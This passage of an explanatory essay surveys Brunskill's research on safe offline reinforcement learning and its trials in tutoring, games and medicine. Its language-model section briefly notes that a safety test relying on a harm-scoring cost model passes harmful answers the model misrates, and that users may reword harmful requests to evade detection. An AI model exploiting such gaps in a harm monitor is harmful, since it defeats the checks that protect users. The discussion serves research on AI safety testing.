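Brunskill has also worked on an approach that builds caution into the search itself. Many offline algorithms estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next situation. Relying on the best action's estimated value is risky when some actions are rare in the logs. Suppose only one student in the logs got no hint after a fifth mistake, and that student happened to do very well. Giving no hint at that point will look excellent, and so will any earlier action that leads students to a fifth mistake.

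Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration*, with Brunskill as a co-author, change the calculation to

$$q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\max_{a'} \zeta(s',a')\, q(s',a')\Big].$$

Here $s'$ is the next situation and $a'$ is an action available there. The filter $\zeta$ is 1 if that pair makes up at least a fraction $b$ of the recorded decisions, and 0 otherwise. Values cannot be negative in this setting, so a rare pair gets the lowest possible value, zero. With 10,000 recorded decisions and $b = 0.001$, a pair must appear at least ten times to pass the filter.

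Some earlier algorithms checked only what share of the time the old policy chose an action in a given situation. If only two students reached a situation and both got a hint, the hint's share is 100%, even though two students are little evidence. Liu and colleagues constructed small problems where this mistake keeps earlier methods from finding the best policy, while their own method finds it.

Their guarantee compares the learned policy with the best policy that rarely leaves the well-covered combinations. With high probability, the learned policy's return falls short of that policy's by no more than an error bound. Part of this bound shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records. In the version with the stronger guarantee, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it, the bound also contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is 1,000 when $\gamma$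 is 0.9. The proof assumes that the formulas the algorithm fits can represent the true values well, and the bound widens if they cannot.

On a pole-balancing task with 10,000 recorded moves, the method beat both imitation of the old policy and the unfiltered algorithm, however random the data were. But the reported results use the best of three values of $b$, and a school could not identify the best value without trying the policies on students. On a simulated hopping robot, an earlier method learned a good policy and then lost it as training continued. Adding the filter prevented this. Liu and colleagues advise more work before anyone relies on such methods, partly because none of them gives a precise confidence interval for how well its policy will do.

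A safety test limits the chance of a specified harm relative to the present policy, but a policy that passes may be only slightly better than the present one. The filter is meant to find the best policy that the data support, but it always produces a policy, and the margin of error may be too wide to rule out that this policy is worse than the present one. It also considers only the return, so it doesn't protect against a separate harm such as low blood sugar. But Liu and colleagues point out that testing every policy on a list, as in the insulin experiment, is infeasible in many problems, and that the 2015 method kept its candidates near the old policy and so could miss better policies that were very different. A school could combine the two approaches by using the filter to find a candidate and then running a safety test on it with held-back sessions.

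Learning from past records still requires choosing an algorithm and settings such as $b$. With few records, a single split into training and test data can favour the wrong choice by chance. In *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (2022), Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, including Brunskill, repeat the split many times, choose the algorithm and settings that do best on average, and retrain on all the data. This makes good use of scarce records but leaves none for a final safety test.

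### Objections to the guarantee

The insulin experiment shows why it matters that the user has to foresee the harm. The algorithm reduced low blood sugar as instructed, but the patient spent more time with high blood sugar. Thomas and colleagues reply that a user who objects to this can constrain high blood sugar instead. When they tried this, all 27 options either broke the new constraint or lowered the return, and the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in every trial. Their reply is a good one, but it only covers harms that someone notices in time.

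The guarantee also depends on future cases resembling the records. If a new curriculum brings in students who give up more easily, a policy judged safe on last year's logs may no longer be safe. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (2022), by Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, partly addresses this by extending Seldonian guarantees to cases where the proportions of different groups change after training. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2022), by Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, including Brunskill, deals with changes over time, including those the policy itself may cause, as when students get used to hints. Its method predicts future performance from how performance has been changing, so it needs the pattern of change to stay the same. Neither method can protect against a kind of change it has no information about.

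A limit on average harm may fail to protect an individual. In the insulin experiment, all the records came from one patient, so the guarantee was specific to that patient, although it still covered an average over days. A tutoring program rarely has enough data on one student for this. Separate constraints for groups of students help, but each constraint then needs enough records from its own group. If a group makes up a tenth of the students, getting the 600 records in the Hoeffding example from that group means holding back about 6,000 records across the school. Each constraint also has its own chance of failing, so with two constraints at 5% each, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 10%.

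The algorithm often returns no solution when the dataset is small. Thomas and colleagues regard this as the right result when an acceptable policy is already in place, because a lack of evidence is a poor reason to drop the guarantee. They concede that the framework may not suit cases where someone has to make a new decision regardless. Keeping a bad policy also does harm. If a school reran the algorithm every month until a candidate passed, twelve runs at 5% could carry a risk of up to 60% that at least one returns a harmful policy. To keep the total risk at 5%, the school would have to divide the 5% among the planned runs or use statistical methods designed for repeated testing.

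A newer method allows a partial change of policy instead of only accepting or rejecting the new one. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a policy known to be safe and limits how much more likely the new policy can make any action. It sets this limit using records from the safe policy, and a strict limit keeps the new policy close to the old one. In experiments on designing biological molecules, moderate limits improved the results because the program wasted fewer tests on designs that could not work. The method guarantees that expected harm stays below a chosen level, whereas the Seldonian guarantee limits the probability of returning a harmful policy. It assumes that the environment stays the same.

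### Training language models

Researchers have recently applied Seldonian guarantees to language models, which developers often train with *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers with high predicted rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a safety test to this process. Thomas co-wrote the paper without Brunskill.

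They train a reward model to score helpfulness and a separate cost model to score harm. They then choose a candidate model that maximises the reward while keeping a deliberately high estimate of its average harm score below a threshold. Finally, the chosen model answers held-back prompts, and a t-test checks whether its average harm score is low enough.

With $\delta$ at 0.1 and 1,000 training prompts, none of 30 trials on a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model returned an unsafe model. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in a row would happen only about 4% of the time, so this is reasonable though not overwhelming support. Every candidate passed the safety test, so there was no evidence that the test catches unsafe ones. Chittepu and colleagues also compared their method with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits average cost without a statistical guarantee, at five cost thresholds.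 In a single trial at each, their method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. GPT-4 rated the new method's answers less harmful on 46% of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29%, with the rest tied.

The objections to Seldonian guarantees are more serious here. The test limits the average score from the cost model. A harmful answer therefore counts as safe if the cost model rates it as harmless, and many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones. Chittepu and colleagues also assume that prompts after release come from the same distribution as those in training, but acknowledge that users may reword harmful requests to avoid detection.

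## What has been tried with students and patients, and what does Brunskill say about safe use?

The clearest test of an offline estimate in Brunskill's work involved Refraction, an online fractions game in which players split laser beams to send the right amount of power to spaceships. Players could quit at any time, and many quit early. In *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (2014), Mandel, Liu, Brunskill and colleagues tried to keep players in the game by changing the order in which it introduced concepts.

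The game had seven concepts, such as halves, ninths and spatial reasoning, each with two to four levels. A policy chose the next concept at six points in the game, leaving one concept out. Its score was the number of concepts a player completed after the first. For about six weeks, a version of the game on the website BrainPOP chose at random among the concepts allowed at each point, and 11,300 players reached the first choice.

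The researchers trained many policies on these logs and estimated their returns with per-decision importance sampling. They split the logs into five consecutive periods and tested each policy on a period left out of its training, because the mix of players changes over time, for example during school holidays. The policy with the highest estimated return adapted to each player, using a model with ten hidden states. Models with 15 or 20 states predicted held-out logs better, but their policies had lower estimated returns.

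Mandel and colleagues then ran four policies on 2,000 new players, 500 for each. The adaptive policy outperformed both random order and the game designers' order by 32%, a gain of 0.38 concepts, or about one level. In her research statement, Brunskill says that the forecast based on the logs was a 30% increase in engagement. The paper does not give the forecast as a percentage. It reports that all four results fell within the 95% intervals around their estimates, and those estimates varied a good deal between periods. The forecast was right, but the close match between 30% and 32% was probably partly luck.

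The designers' order was also a weak baseline, doing slightly worse than random order even though they had playtested it thoroughly. The best fixed order did not differ significantly from random order either. However, the paper reports no direct test of the adaptive policy against the best fixed order, so it is unclear how much adapting helped. The policy mostly chose between two orders. Players who did well in the introduction seemed to get halves next, and the others got spatial puzzles without mathematics.

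The reward counted completed concepts rather than measuring learning, because the researchers could not easily test players who had already left. They argue that completing a concept takes some mastery, but admit that players can get through most levels by trial and error.

Refraction suited importance sampling unusually well because each game had only six decisions, and a program had made them at random with known probabilities. The rules allowed 560 fixed orders, so the logs would have averaged about 20 players per order if every player had finished.

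### Other trials in teaching

In 2019, Brunskill and two colleagues reviewed 41 experiments that compared a policy learned from student data with another way of ordering teaching activities. In 21 of them, the learned policy beat every alternative on at least one measure. Four found a significant benefit only for weaker students, four had mixed results, ten found no significant difference, and in one an alternative won. (These counts add up to 40.)

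This record is less impressive than it looks because many of the alternatives were weak. Among experiments with a positive result, 71% compared the learned policy only with random order or with other policies that nobody had shown to work well, versus 35% of the remaining experiments. Learned policies did best at scheduling flashcards and similar exercises, where they beat the alternatives in 11 of 14 experiments and could use psychologists' models of forgetting. Where one topic builds on another, as in most of school mathematics, no learned policy beat all its alternatives. Only three of the 15 classroom experiments found a significant benefit for students in general.

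The reviewers began the review after two of their own experiments with a fractions tutor found no significant difference between policies. Before the second experiment, they had tested the new policy on simulated students under several models of learning, and it had performed best. The real students differed from those in the older data, and the problems came in a different order.

In a later trial, the policy chose how to respond to a child instead of what to teach next. In *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task* (2023), Ruan, Nie and colleagues asked children in grades 3 to 5 to work out whether a box of chocolates was too heavy for a boat. Whenever a child wrote to the program's guide, a monster from the story, the policy chose among a direct hint, a guiding question, encouragement and a smiley face. Its reward was mainly the child's improvement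 between two eight-point tests, with a penalty of 8 points if the child quit.

In the first study, the algorithm kept learning while 269 children used it, and another 70 used a version without the story or the guide. The researchers used data from this study to choose a fixed policy for a second one. They used weighted importance sampling to compare 108 combinations of algorithm and settings on ten random splits of the data. The combination with the highest estimate imitated the average behaviour of the changing policy from the first study.

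Children with the guide improved by 0.84 points in the first study, compared with 0.44 for the control group. In the second, which had only 35 children in the analysis, children with the guide gained 0.70 points and the control group lost 0.22. Neither difference was statistically significant. The paper's title refers to children who scored 0 to 2 on the first test. With the guide, they gained 2.02 points in the first study and 2.29 in the second. Children who score very low once tend to do better the next time anyway, so the comparison with the control group matters more than the gain. That difference was significant only in the second study, which had seven low-scoring children with the guide and about five without, and it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

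The trial also can't separate the policy's effect from that of the rest of the program, because the control group had no story, no hints and nobody to write to. Ruan and colleagues doubt that the story made the difference, since an earlier study had found no benefit from a story with standard hints. A control group whose guide picked among the same four responses at random would have shown whether the learned policy mattered. The policy did treat children differently, giving direct hints more often to those with higher initial scores and guiding questions more often to low scorers who were anxious about mathematics.

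Brunskill has since worked on a similar design for language models. Developers usually train these models to give the reply that people prefer at each turn, but in tutoring that reply may give the answer away. In *Efficient RL for optimizing conversation level outcomes with an LLM-based tutor*, Nam, Gottesman and colleagues (2025) condense the conversation into a short description of the student's state. A policy optimized for the longer-term result then chooses a general kind of response, and the language model writes the words. This takes less computation than training the whole language model to choose every word.

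The workshop version, *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Multi-turn Student Outcomes with LLM Tutors*, reports 50% better long-term outcomes than prompting alone on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems. But the students were simulated by language models, which may respond well to guiding questions that some children would ignore.

The evidence is better for letting reinforcement learning choose the practice problems while a language model answers questions. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a survey of such tutors, reports that in a five-month high school trial, students given an adaptive sequence of problems did better on a final exam, taken without help, than students given a fixed sequence. The trial covered 770 students at ten schools in Taipei. Both groups had the same chatbot, so the difference can be attributed to the sequencing much more clearly than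 in the chocolate-box study.

### Simulated patients, old records and real patients

Much of Brunskill's work in health care uses simulators, including the insulin and sepsis studies. In *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Liu, Raghu and colleagues also tested an evaluation method on simulated HIV treatment. Other work uses real patients' records, such as the potassium data discussed earlier. In an interview with the physician Russ Altman, Brunskill said her group was studying past doses of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, to see whether an algorithm could match or improve on clinicians' decisions. In her research statement, she also mentions a collaboration with Miguel Hernán at Harvard on using historical data to choose HIV treatments.

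When the *Science* paper appeared in November 2019, Stanford University reported that the group was not ready to test the insulin algorithm on real people. A simulator can show that a method works if patients behave as the programmers assumed, and old records can show what happened under past treatment. Neither can provide the confirmation the researchers got with Refraction, where they ran the new policy on new people and compared the results with the estimate.

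Old medical records also have unobserved confounding, which Refraction's logs did not have. Altman, for example, said he sometimes prescribes a once-a-day drug to someone with two jobs and children, even if a drug taken four times a day is better, and he rarely writes down why. If such patients also do worse for other reasons, such as lack of sleep, the once-a-day drug will look worse than it is, and an algorithm may recommend the four-times-a-day drug to patients who can't keep up with it.

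Clinicians may be able to spot some of these problems if they know which records to check. In *Publications*, Brunskill lists a 2020 paper with Omer Gottesman, Joseph Futoma and others, *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*. A transition is one recorded step, consisting of the patient's condition, the treatment and what followed, and it is influential if removing it would change the estimate a lot. A doctor can check an estimate by reviewing the few most influential transitions, since reading thousands of charts is impractical.

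An example using importance sampling shows why having doctors review records could be worthwhile. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 records, counts survival as 1 and death as 0, and gives one survivor a weight of 357. That patient alone adds 0.357 to the estimated survival rate under the new policy. If a doctor reads the chart and finds that the patient moved to another hospital and nobody knows the outcome, almost 36 percentage points of the estimate have no support. However, this check depends on the doctor's judgement, and doctors who discard only the records that contradict their own practice would introduce a new bias. It would be sensible to agree beforehand on the reasons for excluding a record.

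### Brunskill's views on safe use

Brunskill wants reinforcement learning to come with guarantees because she hopes people outside research groups will use it. In the interview with Altman, she compared this to checking an aircraft's autopilot software before anyone relies on it. In a March 2019 conference talk, *Better Reinforcement Learning for Human in the Loop Systems*, she described her aim as "transparent, accountable reinforcement learning" in high-stakes fields (Brunskill, 2019). That November, commenting on the *Science* paper, she called it essential to think about how algorithms can respect values like safety and fairness as society comes to depend on them.

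Brunskill thinks society should decide what is fair and algorithms should then respect those decisions, including existing laws against discrimination. When Altman asked whether a system should become less accurate for one group so that it treats all groups more equally, she replied that "it shouldn't be computer scientists that are making these calls". The Seldonian framework allows for decisions made by society, but laws seldom contain a number that an algorithm could use. In the grade-prediction experiment, the researchers themselves chose the acceptable gap between men and women.

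Rewards pose a similar difficulty. Brunskill told Altman that researchers often use test scores because the outcomes they care about, such as finishing school or finding a job, take years to observe. The usefulness of a guarantee about test scores depends on how well the scores predict those outcomes.

In *Alumni Q&A*, an interview for the Rhodes Trust, Brunskill (2022) said that AI can do harm either because someone intends it or because people apply it without thinking through the consequences. She supported short statements about possible effects at the end of research papers, and an ethics and society review that some of her colleagues ran for internal funding proposals. She also hoped for "thoughtful regulation", but didn't say what it should require. She regretted that these methods were used so much more to maximise the time people spend watching videos than in prenatal care or children's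 literacy, so she evidently sees a downside to leaving them unused too.

### Testing intuition against data

In Stanford University's January 2026 article *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills*, Brunskill said she did not think ordinary people, herself included, could guess which educational technologies work. She added that recommending one way of teaching always means replacing another, so data should support the recommendation.

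Her example was a study of about 200,000 American students who used Khan Academy, a non-profit website where students practise mathematics and move on once they have mastered a skill. She wrote it with researchers at the University of Toronto and two at Khan Academy, whose research advisory board she sits on. The students used the site for only about six hours a year on average. More use was associated with slightly higher scores on an outside test, and the relationship was roughly linear. This surprised Brunskill, who had expected no benefit below some minimum amount of practice.

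So her intuition was wrong, as she says intuitions can be. But the study was not a randomised trial, and teachers who assign more practice may also be better teachers in other ways. The researchers tried to account for this by following students over several years, which helps with differences that stay constant but not with all those that change. Brunskill acknowledged that other factors could still have contributed to the result.

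A randomised trial has since provided a partial check. Philip Oreopoulos, one of Brunskill's co-authors on the Khan Academy study, ran it in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two school years. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low (2026) randomly chose one or two of each school's three grades to use Khan Academy and its AI tutor, Khanmigo, in their remedial mathematics sessions. Khanmigo gives hints and asks questions but withholds answers. The other grades kept their usual remedial teaching, which in 14 of the schools included other practice software.

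The program raised scores by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The implied gain for a student who took part throughout the second year was 0.14 standard deviations. Good one-to-one human tutoring raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, but it often costs several thousand dollars per student each year, while this program cost about $15.

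The gain per hour of practice was close to the estimate from the earlier study, in which students had no AI tutor. This supports the earlier estimate if Khanmigo contributed little. If Khanmigo helped a lot, practice alone must have helped less than the earlier study suggested. The trial can't separate their effects because the chosen grades received the website and the tutor together, but the usage records make a large contribution from Khanmigo unlikely. Although 96% of students tried it at least once, the typical student wrote to it on only a third of practice days and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by default, with no detectable effect on how much students used it.

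Brunskill had said that same month that researchers wanted to know what effect a Socratic dialogue with such a program would have. These students had too little dialogue with the program to tell. A policy that chooses the best reply to each message would have had few messages to answer, so a method like Nam and colleagues' could help only if students first had a reason to write.

In an earlier experiment, described in *The GPT Surprise*, Nie, Chandak, Brunskill and colleagues (2024) gave some students in a very large online coding class free access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, through the course website. New features usually make students more active in a course, and had done so in this one before, but students offered GPT-4 became significantly less engaged. However, students from countries that score low on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life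 expectancy, engaged more when they had access.

The title of the 2024 version says that the chatbot "increased" the exam performance of students who adopted it, but the title of the version published in 2025 says only "may increase". The caution is justified because students chose whether to use GPT-4 and whether to take the optional exam, and those who did both may have been more motivated to begin with.
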